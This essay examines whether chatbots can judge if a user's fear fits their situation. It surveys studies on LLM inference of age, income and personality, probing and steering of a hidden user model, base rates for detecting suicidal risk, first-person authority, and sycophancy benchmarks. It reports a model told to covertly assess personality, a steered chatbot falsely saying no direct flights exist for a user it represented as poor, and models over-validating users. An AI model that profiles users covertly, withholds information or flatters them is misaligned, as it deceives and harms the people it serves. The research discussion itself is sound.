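Suppose Marta writes, "I can't do interviews after half past two because of the school run." She has not said that she has children, but a model could infer it in four steps:

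1. Pick out the informative detail, which here is "school run".
2. Connect it with a kind of person. People who mention doing the school run usually have a child at school.
3. Consider alternatives. At 52, Marta could be the child's grandmother, or a paid childminder.
4. Choose the likeliest answer and attach a confidence, such as "has school-age children, 0.8".

A network doesn't have to separate these steps internally, but developers can instruct it to write out the result. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a model to list a user's attributes, each with a reason and a confidence from 0 to 1. Explicit or very clear facts get at least 0.9, clearly implied ones 0.6 to 0.89, weakly implied ones 0.3 to 0.59, and speculation below 0.3.

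The model generates its confidence score the same way it generates its guess, so a score of 0.8 need not mean that it is right 80 per cent of the time. Piastra and Catellani (2025), in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, asked for confidence scores and found that the model had trouble recognising when a text was too unrepresentative to judge from. Letting a model decline to guess may help. A prompt in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) has a model guess 24 attributes from summaries of past conversations, but tells it to answer "undetermined" if it has no basis for a guess.

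The prompt in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* also asks for stable, general facts about the user. That makes sense for personalising a chatbot, but whether a fear fits the user's situation often depends on temporary facts, such as how much money Marta has this month.

### Reddit posts and chat histories

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) is the first comprehensive study of how well language models infer personal attributes from text. In one example, a commuter complains about getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn", and GPT-4 deduces that the commuter lives in Melbourne, where this manoeuvre is common.

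The researchers gave nine models the comments from 520 real Reddit profiles and asked them to infer eight attributes of the users. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was 98 per cent for sex, 86 per cent for location, 78 per cent for age and 62.5 per cent for income.

These figures cover only the attributes that the researchers could infer from the profiles with reasonable certainty. They could do so for 1,066 of the 4,160 combinations of profile and attribute, or about a quarter. They could infer income for only 40 profiles, so the study doesn't show whether GPT-4 could have inferred it for the other profiles, more than nine in ten of the total. The researchers also scored GPT-4 against their own inferences rather than answers from the posters, so it got credit whenever it made the same mistake they did.

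In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with their own answers about themselves. They removed messages in which users stated things like their age, gender or family role. An open model, Llama 3.3 70B, then guessed three attributes from the remaining messages. The table compares its F1 scores with those of a simpler program trained on features of the histories and those from always giving the most common answer.

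| | Llama 3.3 70B | Simpler program | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

Some of this success was easy, since someone who writes in Portuguese is probably Brazilian. On age, the model barely beat the simpler program. It did not place any of the 59 users aged 45 or over in that age group, so it would probably have taken both Marta and Owen for younger people if the redundancy message had left out "I'm 52".

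The researchers also tested how well the model could infer income for 212 of the Indian participants. It scored 0.56 from their chats and 0.62 from their Google searches. Income was among the hardest facts to infer in both studies, though it is among the most useful for judging whether a user's fear of losing their job fits their situation.

### Personality

Psychologists often describe personality by the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other unpleasant feelings). A persuader might want to know a user's traits because a warning may upset an anxious person more than a calm person.

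Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the last 200 status updates of 1,000 Facebook users. The models' estimates correlated at 0.29 on average with the users' answers to a personality questionnaire. Programs trained for this task had reached 0.37 in earlier research. The models did about as well as friends who had rated 68 of the users on a ten-question form, whose ratings correlated with the users' own at 0.30.

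A chatbot can infer personality better if it steers the conversation. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 people exchange 15 messages with GPT-4. The average correlation was 0.44 when GPT-4 was told to secretly draw out the user's personality, 0.22 when it was told only to get to know the user, and 0.12 when it acted as an ordinary assistant. People found the covert assessment as pleasant and natural as the conversation meant only to get to know them.

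More recent results vary widely. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three models on interviews in which people talked about recent emotional and social experiences. No correlation between the models' scores and the participants' questionnaire scores exceeded 0.27, although repeated runs produced nearly the same scores. A model can therefore be consistent and still be wrong about the person. The questionnaire had only ten questions for the five traits, so its scores may have been unreliable.

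By contrast, a guided conversation in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) produced correlations of 0.38 to 0.58. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026), Wright, Ringwald and colleagues had seven commercial models score people's spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores agreed with people's self-ratings at least as well as other people's ratings usually do, and averaging the seven models worked best. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind*, the study did not test whether accuracy differed by age, gender or race.

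In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) used 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained a small model to sort users into three groups on each personality trait. The model did better than guessing in several cases. The abstract's best example is extraversion, where accuracy on chats about relationships and personal reflection was 44 per cent above the baseline, or about 48 per cent if the baseline was one in three. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports accuracy of up to 60 per cent for agreeableness and emotional stability.

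Correlations like these say little about any one person. Suppose a chatbot uses its estimate only to decide whether a user is above or below average on a trait. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the share of users it gets right is

share correct = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation and the angle is in radians. Guessing would get half of them right.

| What the model worked from | Correlation | Users placed on the right side of average |
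|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use as an assistant | 0.12 | 54% |
| A chat to get to know the user | 0.22 | 57% |
| 200 Facebook posts | 0.29 | 59% |
| A chat steered towards personality | 0.44 | 65% |
| Guided conversation, best trait | 0.58 | 70% |

An advertiser sending a million messages could profit from 59 per cent accuracy, but an adviser with the same accuracy would have a 41 per cent chance of misjudging Marta. Even at the best accuracy in the table, that chance would be 30 per cent.

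### A user model inside the network

A system can also represent guesses about a user in its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, without writing them in a reply or in stored notes. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for such a user model in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot that represents each piece of text at each layer as a list of 5,120 numbers.

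They first had language models write thousands of conversations while playing users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. After the last user message in each conversation, they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations at that point. They then trained a linear probe, a simple formula that gives each number a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

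p = σ(x · θ)

Here x is the list of activations, θ is the list of weights, and the function σ converts the weighted sum to a number between 0 and 1. One probe might give the probability that the user is an older adult, and another the probability that the user is an adolescent. The best probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time on conversations not used in training.

A probe can find information that the chatbot never uses. To check for this, Chen and colleagues changed the activations and watched what happened to the replies:

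new activations = old activations + N × v

The vector v points towards an attribute, such as low socioeconomic status, and N sets how strongly the researchers push the chatbot's representation of the user in that direction. When they asked about getting to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they pushed the representation towards low status, it claimed that no direct flights were available. They tried 30 questions for each attribute, and the replies shifted in the expected direction in 93 to 100 per cent of cases.

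This chatbot's stored notes contained no entry describing the user as poor. Asking the chatbot whether it had inferred this wouldn't have been reliable either, because language models often give convincing but false explanations of their own replies.

The high accuracy was measured on invented users, and a probe may do much worse with real people, because a model told to play a poor person will probably produce a recognisable stereotype of one. LLaMa2Chat-13B is also small and dates from 2023. The experiment shows that a chatbot can have a hidden user model that affects its answers, but it doesn't show how accurate these user models are in today's systems.

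### Looking for a rare vulnerability

Developers have good reason to look for vulnerability, meaning a condition that makes a person easier to harm or influence against their interests. In a study of personal advice by Kempermann and colleagues, replies that were safe for most people were rated unsafe for highly vulnerable users. But some of the most serious vulnerabilities are rare, which makes looking for them difficult.

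OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect and that the figure may change significantly as its methods improve. The estimate excludes people who think about suicide but give no explicit sign of it.

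Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90 per cent, which means that it flags 90 per cent of the users who are at risk, and a specificity of 99 per cent, which means that it leaves alone 99 per cent of those who are not. These two figures are illustrative and do not describe OpenAI's system. In a million users with OpenAI's estimated prevalence, the result would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
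|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Not at risk | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags, about 12 per cent, are correct. The detector wrongly flags just one in a hundred people who are not at risk, but there are so many of these people that wrong flags outnumber correct ones by more than seven to one.

Bayes's rule gives the same answer. The flag's likelihood ratio is 90 (0.90/0.01), which turns odds of about 1 to 666 into odds of about 1 to 7.4.

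A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people. If specificity rose to 99.9 per cent and sensitivity fell to 60 per cent, the detector would flag 900 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so nearly half of its flags would be right. It would also miss 600 people at risk instead of 150. OpenAI describes the same trade-off and says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases.

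Whether 12 per cent is good enough depends on what the chatbot does with the flag. A flagged user is about 80 times as likely to be at risk as the average user. Acting on the flag is worthwhile if the benefit to one person at risk exceeds the harm to 7.4 people who aren't. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI began to route some conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason before they answer. A user flagged by mistake loses little from that. Withholding bad news about a redundancy offer from all 11,335 people would be much harder to justify.

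When a vulnerability is more common, a larger share of a detector's flags are correct. If 20 per cent of users had very little in savings and a detector of low savings were equally accurate, 96 per cent of its flags would be right. But the results on income give no reason to think that a model could infer low savings from chats with anything like 99 per cent specificity.

### Harms from wrong guesses and right ones

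Suppose Owen writes about his redundancy, "I'm 52 and I can't wait for it all to be over." He means the job. A detector might flag the sentence, and the chatbot might answer a question about pensions with the number of a crisis line. Owen would probably only be annoyed, but he might stop confiding in the chatbot. If the flag led the chatbot to soften its account of the redundancy offer, he could make a worse decision without knowing why.

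Missed cases can be far more serious. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that some content got past the company's safeguards because a classifier underestimated its severity. A missed case is also dangerous if a chatbot treats the lack of a flag as a sign that the user can handle a frightening message. In the illustrative table, 150 of the unflagged users are at risk, and nothing distinguishes them from the other 988,515.

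One remedy is to combine evidence from several conversations. OpenAI has developed safety summaries, which help ChatGPT take account of earlier signs of risk. A remark that seems harmless by itself may look worrying given what the user wrote last week. But if a summary recorded Owen's remark as a sign of suicidal intent, the mistake could affect his later conversations too.

Errors are also more common for some groups than for others. Zaman and Garimella examined 600 of Llama's explanations for its guesses. Llama tended to treat technical topics as a sign of being male, technical skill as a sign of being Western, fluent English as a sign of being American, and modern interests as a sign of youth. It misidentified 165 of the 360 women as men and placed about half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain.

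Such errors could distort a model's judgement of whether an emotion fits the user's situation. If a 58-year-old woman in Lahore asks in fluent English about losing her programming job, the model might infer that the user is a young man in Seattle. It would then probably underestimate how hard it will be for her to find another job. Because the inference depends partly on how she writes, someone in the same position who used more local expressions might get different advice.

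Peters and Matz also found that women rated themselves higher than men on neuroticism, but the models' estimates showed no such difference. Women rated themselves as more agreeable than men did, and the models exaggerated this gap. On several traits, the models' estimates were less accurate for men than for women.

A chatbot that judges a user to be vulnerable may become condescending. The Hawaii example shows how this could happen without anyone intending it. The model gave less information to the user it represented as poor, and that user had no way of knowing. A chatbot might also leave the tax rules out of its reply to Marta because her spelling suggested little schooling. If the rules affect how much of the payment she keeps, the omission hurts her even if the chatbot guessed her education correctly.

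A correct guess can harm a user by exposing what they chose to keep private. As *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) points out, separate disclosures may together reveal things that users do not expect them to. If Marta asks her employer's chatbot on different days about sick pay, travel to a hospital and wigs, it could infer that she is having treatment for cancer. She might welcome a gentler tone, but if the chatbot recorded the inference where her manager could read it, she might lose her job.

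Users cannot easily prevent such inferences by being careful. *Beyond PII* (2025) notes that tools for removing personal details do little about implicit clues, such as a landmark that identifies a city. When Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial anonymiser that removed place names, GPT-4 still inferred location correctly about 55 per cent of the time, down from 86 per cent.

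### Why a correct trait does not settle fit

Suppose a chatbot correctly infers that Marta scores high on neuroticism. This helps it predict how frightened she will feel, but not how frightened she has reason to be. The toy program's formula for fear has no term for temperament, because her job is equally at risk whether she is anxious or calm by nature.

Knowing the trait could even mislead the chatbot into putting Marta's fear down to her temperament and reassuring her, although she has only two months' savings and two children to support. Zaman and Garimella, who sorted users' messages, noted that descriptions of fear or detachment do not by themselves establish a diagnosis. Even a diagnosis would not show that the fear was misplaced, because people with anxiety disorders also lose their jobs.

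Some attributes affect whether an emotion fits the user's situation because they change how dangerous something is for that person. Aisha's history of anorexia, for example, makes dieting more dangerous for her. The chatbot would still need other facts to judge whether the emotion fits.

If Pál-Wallin is right about fit, what a person cares about matters most, and the Big Five are too general to show it. The Owen who longs to retire and the Owen who loves his work could score the same on all five traits, even though different emotions fit their situations.

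## Can the user's own account settle the matter?

A chatbot could ask Marta about her feelings and finances instead of inferring them from clues. People normally presume that others' sincere reports about their own minds are correct, a presumption philosophers call first-person authority. If the presumption also covered whether an emotion fits, a persuader could ask users whether their fear was appropriate and believe the answer.

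### Where the authority comes from

In *First Person Authority*, Donald Davidson observes that we presume people are right about what they themselves believe, want or fear, but not about other people's attitudes. Evidence from others can defeat this presumption, but Davidson thinks it is stronger than our trust in an eyewitness. An eyewitness loses credibility if he turns out to be prejudiced or short-sighted, while someone who has been wrong about his own attitudes still has a special claim to be right about them.

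This authority is puzzling because people usually say what they think or feel without consulting evidence, and claims made without evidence are not usually more trustworthy than claims based on it. Davidson looks for an explanation in language. Suppose Marta writes, "There will be cuts." She and the chatbot both know that she holds this sentence to be true and that she knows what she means by it, so she knows what she believes. The chatbot may not, because it has to work out whether she means cuts to jobs or to budgets. Marta does not have to interpret herself this way, and nobody could interpret her without presuming that she generally knows what she means.

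On this view, a chatbot can accept a true report and still misunderstand it. Marta is the authority on her own fear, but if she writes that she is "scared" of staying, the chatbot has to work out whether she means unease or dread.

Richard Moran explains the authority differently. He holds that people can know their own attitudes without observing themselves, in a passage from his book *Authority and Estrangement* quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Topics in Philosophy of Mind* (2003). Gertler's *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency* (2018) places him among the "agentialists", who trace self-knowledge to people's ability to commit themselves to their attitudes and bring them into line with their reasons. On this view, when Marta says she intends to refuse the offer, she commits herself to refusing, which no observer can do for her. Gertler defends the rival view that self-knowledge rests on empirical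 justification.

Moran's approach suits beliefs and intentions better than fears, because someone can conclude that flying is safe and still be terrified on the plane. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003, revised 2021), agentialists limit their account to attitudes that represent a person's commitments.

Expressivists instead explain the authority of people's statements about their own minds by their capacity for self-expression. Roughly, saying "I'm frightened" expresses fear somewhat as a gasp does, so it would be odd to ask the speaker for evidence. Other philosophers think this authority comes mainly from social convention. On their view, if you say you believe it is raining and I reply "No, you don't", I have misunderstood how people talk about minds.

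*Introduction: Self-Knowledge in Perspective* describes an approach on which people's authority about their own minds does not simply follow from the greater reliability of their self-reports. If that is right, a chatbot that could read people's feelings more accurately than they could themselves would not, for that reason alone, have the standing to overrule them.

### "I feel afraid", "I have no savings" and "my fear is reasonable"

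None of these explanations gives people special authority about the world outside their own minds. Davidson's example is a man who claims to have noticed that a house is on fire. He has authority about whether he believes this, but not about whether the house is on fire. A user's message about redundancy can also mix claims about what the user believes with claims about what is happening.

| Report | What it concerns | What could show that it is wrong | How a chatbot should treat it |
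|---|---|---|---|
| "I feel afraid" | felt emotion | little, apart from how she behaves over time | accept it unless there is strong reason for doubt |
| "I have no savings" | circumstances | a bank statement | believe it, as it would any well-placed witness |
| "My fear is reasonable" | whether the fear is justified or fits | facts about the employer, or a flaw in her reasoning | consider her reasons |

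The user can report her savings reliably because she can look at her account. Her husband could do so just as reliably if he could see it too. She may have forgotten an old pension or be lying, but a chatbot usually has no better source than her.

A user who says "My fear is reasonable" could mean that her evidence supports the fear or that the fear fits her situation. She knows better than the chatbot what evidence she has, though she may have weighed it badly. Whether the fear fits depends partly on what the company plans to do, and her manager may know more about that than she does.

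The chatbot still needs her account. When she says "I would be lost without this job", she is reporting what she cares about, so she has some of the authority she has when she says "I feel afraid". Her statement is directly relevant to what she has at stake. If Pál-Wallin is right that fit depends on a person's concerns, it is even more directly relevant to whether her fear fits her situation. But she can be an authority on how much the job matters to her without knowing how likely she is to lose it.

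### Asking compared with imagining

A persuader who does not ask might try to imagine the user's point of view. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) tested how well this works in the 25 experiments of *Perspective Mistaking*. They asked people to judge emotions from faces and postures, tell real smiles from fake ones, detect lies, and predict the tastes and opinions of strangers or partners. They told only some participants to imagine the other person's point of view.

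Of 336 people who read descriptions of eight of these tests, 68 per cent expected the instruction to help. Across all 25 experiments, it slightly reduced accuracy, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = −0.23). It tended to make people rely less on their own point of view, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate.

Only the last experiment tested asking the other person directly. The researchers recruited 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. In each couple, one partner predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Before predicting, some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were that partner. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all of the statements or half of them. A control group used whatever strategy they liked.

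| | Exactly right, out of 20 | Expected to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Own strategy | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements | 6.4 to 7.4 | 13.5 to 14.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Random guessing would have got about three right. Predictors who asked their partners for the answers had an obvious advantage, although the partners answered in words, which the predictors still had to turn into numbers. More surprisingly, those who had asked did not rate themselves as more confident than those who had not. Epley and Eyal's review *Through a looking glass darkly* (2019) likewise concludes that asking is the most widely effective method, but that people seem largely unable to tell when they are using an effective one.

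The couples were predicting opinions, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about emotions. But its result is consistent with CAREBench, where narrators' own answers helped the language models and the models' guesses at those answers mostly did not.

Asking also has a narrow effect. Couples who discussed half of the statements improved only on that half, because the researchers had chosen unrelated statements. A chatbot that asks Owen about his savings may likewise still not know that he longs to retire.

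### What people get wrong about themselves

People are much worse at explaining their reactions than at reporting them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

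In another experiment, closer to an emotional appeal, they gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out did not detectably change how moved the students were, yet 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had increased the scene's impact. A user frightened by a chatbot's reply may similarly be wrong about which sentence frightened her.

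Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know more about their own emotions than observers do, but argued that this knowledge creates an illusion of also knowing the causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wilson later wrote that the original argument was wrong about responses with conscious causes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who cite the stocking study confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, which may still be open to introspection.

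An experiment described by Nisbett and Wilson casts some doubt on reports of fear, but it is weak grounds for telling anyone that he is not as frightened as he says. People with a phobia of snakes looked at slides of snakes while listening to a recording of a calm heartbeat that they thought was their own. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than a control group did, but when asked directly, they did not say they were any less afraid. Either they had become less afraid without realising it, or they were just as afraid and somewhat braver, and the experiment does not show which.

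The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel is more sceptical about introspection in general. He suspects that people's judgements about their experience depend heavily on their judgements about the world, which he considers more secure. If so, Marta might judge how anxious she is partly by how bad her situation looks. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Russell Hurlburt studied introspection together but still disagreed about how far to trust it.

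People can also be wrong about their own personalities. *Who Knows What About a Person?* (Vazire, 2010) argues that people are the best judges of their own traits when those traits are hard to observe, such as neuroticism, while others judge better when a trait reflects well or badly on the person. In a summary for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire gives intelligence and beauty as examples of the second kind. People's self-ratings on such traits had almost no relationship to reality, because some people overestimated themselves while some underestimated themselves. Those close to them gave generous ratings but still ranked people in roughly the right order.

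Other people's judgements can also predict someone's later behaviour better than that person's own judgements. W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge* reports a study in which acquaintances' judgements did so in nearly every comparison, for characteristics that included talkativeness and feeling cheated by life.

For someone with a redundancy offer, the most important judgement of this kind is probably how employable they are. "Nobody would hire me at 52" is closer to a rating of one's own intelligence than to a report of one's bank balance, even though it sounds like a fact about the user's circumstances. A former colleague might judge this more accurately than the user. Vazire's results don't suggest that a chatbot would, because the people in her research who judged participants better than they judged themselves were friends and relatives who had known them for years.

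### Overruling the user

A chatbot could contradict Marta's report of what she feels ("You're not really frightened, you're just tired") or her view that the feeling is reasonable ("You're overreacting"). It should almost never contradict her report without strong evidence. It may be right that she is overreacting, but it should give her a reason based on the offer, such as the company's guarantee of her post for three years. Giving her that reason treats her as someone who can reconsider.

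Gaslighting means leading people to distrust their own perceptions, memories or feelings. A chatbot that honestly disagrees with a user is not gaslighting, even if it turns out to be wrong. But a chatbot that answered each of Marta's worries by telling her she always imagines the worst would attack her confidence in her own judgement without telling her anything about her job. According to *Moran on self-knowledge and practical agency*, Moran regards the inability to speak with authority about one's own mind as an ethically damaging defect. Persistent contradiction could push someone towards that inability.

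The reason for dismissing an emotion can also make the dismissal unjust. If a man in Akron had put Sojourner Truth's indignation down to female excitability, he would have wronged her by explaining away her indignation instead of considering her argument. He would also have missed whatever she could have taught him about the treatment of women. A chatbot that attributes Marta's fear to neuroticism makes the same mistake, and may never learn about the hiring freeze that caused her fear.

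People may even come to believe a false account of their own feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kate, who trusts her therapist and believes him when he wrongly tells her that she distrusts her mother. If a chatbot tells Marta that she sounds resentful of her manager, she might accept this as Kate did, especially because models can choose emotion words that experts find as apt as the writer's own. Her next message might begin, "Since I resent my manager so much..."

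### Believing everything the user says

Complete deference avoids these harms but causes others, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its users will be prone to it.

A user may be misinformed. Suppose a normally reliable colleague has told Marta that anyone who refuses the offer will get nothing if they lose their job later. In fact, they would get a smaller payment. Her fear of staying is justified by what she was told, but it is too strong for her actual situation. If the chatbot defers to her, she may accept the offer because of a mistake that one sentence could have corrected.

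A user may be deluded. If a man is convinced that his employer has hidden a device in his bedroom to drive him out, his terror is real, and denying it would be false and unkind. A chatbot can acknowledge that he is frightened, but if it agreed that his terror was reasonable, it would be endorsing the delusion.

Someone else may also be putting pressure on the user. A woman might write "I'm happy to take the money" while her husband, who wants it for his debts, reads over her shoulder. First-person authority applies to sincere reports, and hers may not be sincere. A chatbot cannot see the husband, so it can at most notice that her answer is unusually short or conflicts with what she wrote the day before, and ask again at another time.

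### Reports that the appeal has produced

The user's account is also weaker evidence when the chatbot is trying to persuade. Suppose the chatbot warns Marta about unemployment at 52, and she replies, "You're right, I'm really scared now." Her report is probably true. But the chatbot set out to frighten her, so her fear shows that the warning worked and is little evidence that fear fits her situation. If the chatbot counted her reply as confirmation, it would have to count almost any emotion it succeeded in evoking as fitting.

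A user's report of fear is weaker evidence after a frightening message, and Bayes's rule can show by how much. In an invented example, a chatbot starts with a 50 per cent estimate that fear of staying fits a user's situation. Before any appeal, 60 per cent of users whose situation it fits say they are afraid, compared with 20 per cent of the others, so a report of fear raises the estimate to 75 per cent. After a frightening message, the figures are 95 and 80 per cent, and the same report raises the estimate to only about 54 per cent.

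| | Chance that fear fits if the user reports fear | Chance that it fits if the user reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Before the appeal | 75% | 33% |
| After the appeal | 54% | 20% |

After the appeal, a report of fear hardly changes the estimate, because nearly everyone is now afraid. With these figures, a report of calm becomes more informative. If Owen reads the same alarming paragraph and says it doesn't worry him, the chatbot should take that seriously and not try a stronger warning.

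What the user says about her circumstances is more reliable. A frightening message does not change the balance in Marta's bank account, so if she replies that she has only two months' savings, she has given the chatbot new evidence. Her fear may still affect which facts she mentions, so she might leave out that the other local employer is hiring.

Asking Marta afterwards how she felt before the appeal may not solve the problem. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which George Goethals and Richard Reckman surveyed high school students about busing, the policy of transporting children to other schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, they put students who agreed with each other into groups of three, with a fourth who secretly worked for the researchers and argued the opposite view. Most of the students who had supported busing turned against it.

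The researchers then asked the students to recall their original answers and reminded them that their accuracy would be checked. A control group remembered accurately. But the students who had originally supported busing recalled, on average, having opposed it, and more strongly than the original opponents recalled opposing it. None of the students reported that the discussion had changed their position.

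These were opinions about a public issue, and the persuader was another teenager in the room, so feelings about a job offer might be easier to remember. If they aren't, a chatbot could talk a user into fear, and she could sincerely insist that she had been afraid all along.

### Asking beforehand

The chatbot can ask how the user feels before making the appeal, and keep the answer. If Marta wrote on Monday that she was "a bit unsettled" and on Tuesday, after the chatbot's warning, that she was terrified, the chatbot can compare the two answers. A manager's speech or an alarming article may have influenced Monday's answer, but the chatbot's warning did not.

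Whether asking first helps depends on how the chatbot asks. "How worried are you about losing your job?" presupposes that the user is worried, and she may say she is out of politeness. "How would you feed your children if they let you go next year?" could reveal what she has at stake, but it is also a frightening appeal. Her answer would then have the same weakness as one given after a warning, although the transcript would appear to show that the chatbot had checked first.

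A less leading question would be "How do you feel about the offer?", followed by questions about what she would do if she took it and if she stayed. Asking about both options matters because neutrally worded questions can still lead her if they all concern the dangers of one option.

Marta is unlikely to notice if a question has led her. The shoppers did not realise that the position of the stockings affected their choice, and the students were wrong about what moved them in Updike's scene. To find out whether the chatbot put the fear into her answer, it would be better to read its questions than to ask her.

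## Can mirroring and validating a feeling replace judging whether it fits?

A chatbot that cannot tell whether Marta's fear fits her situation might try to avoid judging it. It could mirror the fear by reflecting it back in similar words or tone, or validate it by telling her that it is understandable or right. Counsellors do both, and neither seems to require knowing what her company will do next year. Whether the chatbot avoids judging the fear depends on exactly what it tells her.

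### Four replies to the same fear

Suppose again that a colleague has wrongly told Marta that anyone who refuses the offer will get nothing if they lose their job later. She writes that she is scared of staying. A sympathetic reply could do any of four things:

| Act | Reply | What would make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the feeling | "You sound scared." | she isn't scared |
| Calling it understandable | "Given what your colleague told you, it makes sense that you're scared." | something else scared her |
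| Calling it right | "You're right to be this scared." | staying is less dangerous for her than she feels it to be |
| Endorsing the belief behind it | "They'd leave you with nothing." | she would get a smaller payment |

The first two replies can be true whatever the company's terms are. Marta can correct the first, since she is normally the authority on what she feels. To give the third, the chatbot has to judge whether her feeling fits her situation, so it needs to know about her job and finances. The fourth repeats a falsehood.

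A chatbot can do one of the last two acts without the other. Some fear of staying fits Marta's situation even though her colleague was wrong, because she could still lose her income. A chatbot that knew this could tell her she has reason to worry and also correct the mistake about the payment.

By "understandable," the chatbot may mean only that it can see what caused the fear, while Marta takes it to mean that the fear is reasonable. Adding "given what your colleague told you" reduces this risk because it leaves open whether the colleague was right. Saying only "That's completely understandable" doesn't prompt her to ask.

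### Levels of validation in therapy

Therapists draw a similar line. According to Psychiatric Times, the psychologist Marsha Linehan developed dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), which distinguishes six levels of validation. Sheppard Pratt, an American mental-health provider, describes them roughly as follows:

1. Pay attention.
2. Reflect back what the person has communicated, without judging it.
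3. Look for what is true but unsaid.
4. Connect the feeling with its causes, such as the person's history, physical state or current events.
5. Tell the person that the feeling makes sense because it fits the facts.
6. Be genuine, and treat the person as an equal.

In DBT's levels of validation, the therapist begins to judge whether a feeling fits at level 5. At level 4, a feeling can be understandable even if it is based on false information. Triangle Area DBT's *Validation by the Six Levels* gives the example of someone who has the wrong time for an appointment and panics about being late, even though they are an hour early. At level 5, according to FRTC's *The Levels of Validation in DBT*, the therapist shows agreement as well as understanding.

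The usual instruction to clinicians is to validate at the highest level possible, but Sheppard Pratt adds that DBT therapists validate only what is valid, so they have to judge the facts before they use level 5. A chatbot that followed the instruction without judging the facts would tell every frightened user that their fear fits them.

### How often chatbots validate and agree

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users excessively. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a benchmark for measuring it in personal advice. They gave eight models 3,027 requests for advice that people had also answered. GPT-4o classified the replies, and when checked, its labels matched the majority view of three human annotators more than 83 per cent of the time.

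| What the reply does | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's emotion | 76% | 22% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 90% | 60% |
| Uses hedged or indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests only ways of coping or thinking, not ways to change the situation | 53% | 17% |

In one example, someone wanted to become more fearless after some bad falls from a longboard and a near miss with a car. A human adviser replied that the fear was normal and "a valuable friend". GPT-4o offered strategies for rebuilding confidence. It accepted that the fear was a problem to overcome and so in effect treated it as unfitting, although the near miss suggests the danger was real.

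The figure of 76 per cent makes validation look worse than it is. *FIGS* (2026) points out that ELEPHANT's validation score counts any acknowledgement of a feeling, even one that opens a correct and independent reply. "You sound scared, but you would still get a payment" counts the same as flattery. The *FIGS* researchers also wrote cold replies to minimise ELEPHANT's scores, and most of these failed a separate test of appropriate validation.

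The conference version of the *ELEPHANT* benchmark (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes a counterpart test that is harder to dispute. Researchers give a model a real conflict from each side's point of view and check whether it tells both narrators that they are not at fault, so nobody has to decide who was right. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calls this the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because siding with both people requires inconsistent moral judgements.

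A similar test might work for emotions. Researchers could have two users describe the same redundancy offer, savings and goals to a chatbot, with one sounding terrified and the other calm. If the chatbot told both that they felt exactly as they should, it would be following their tone and not their situation.

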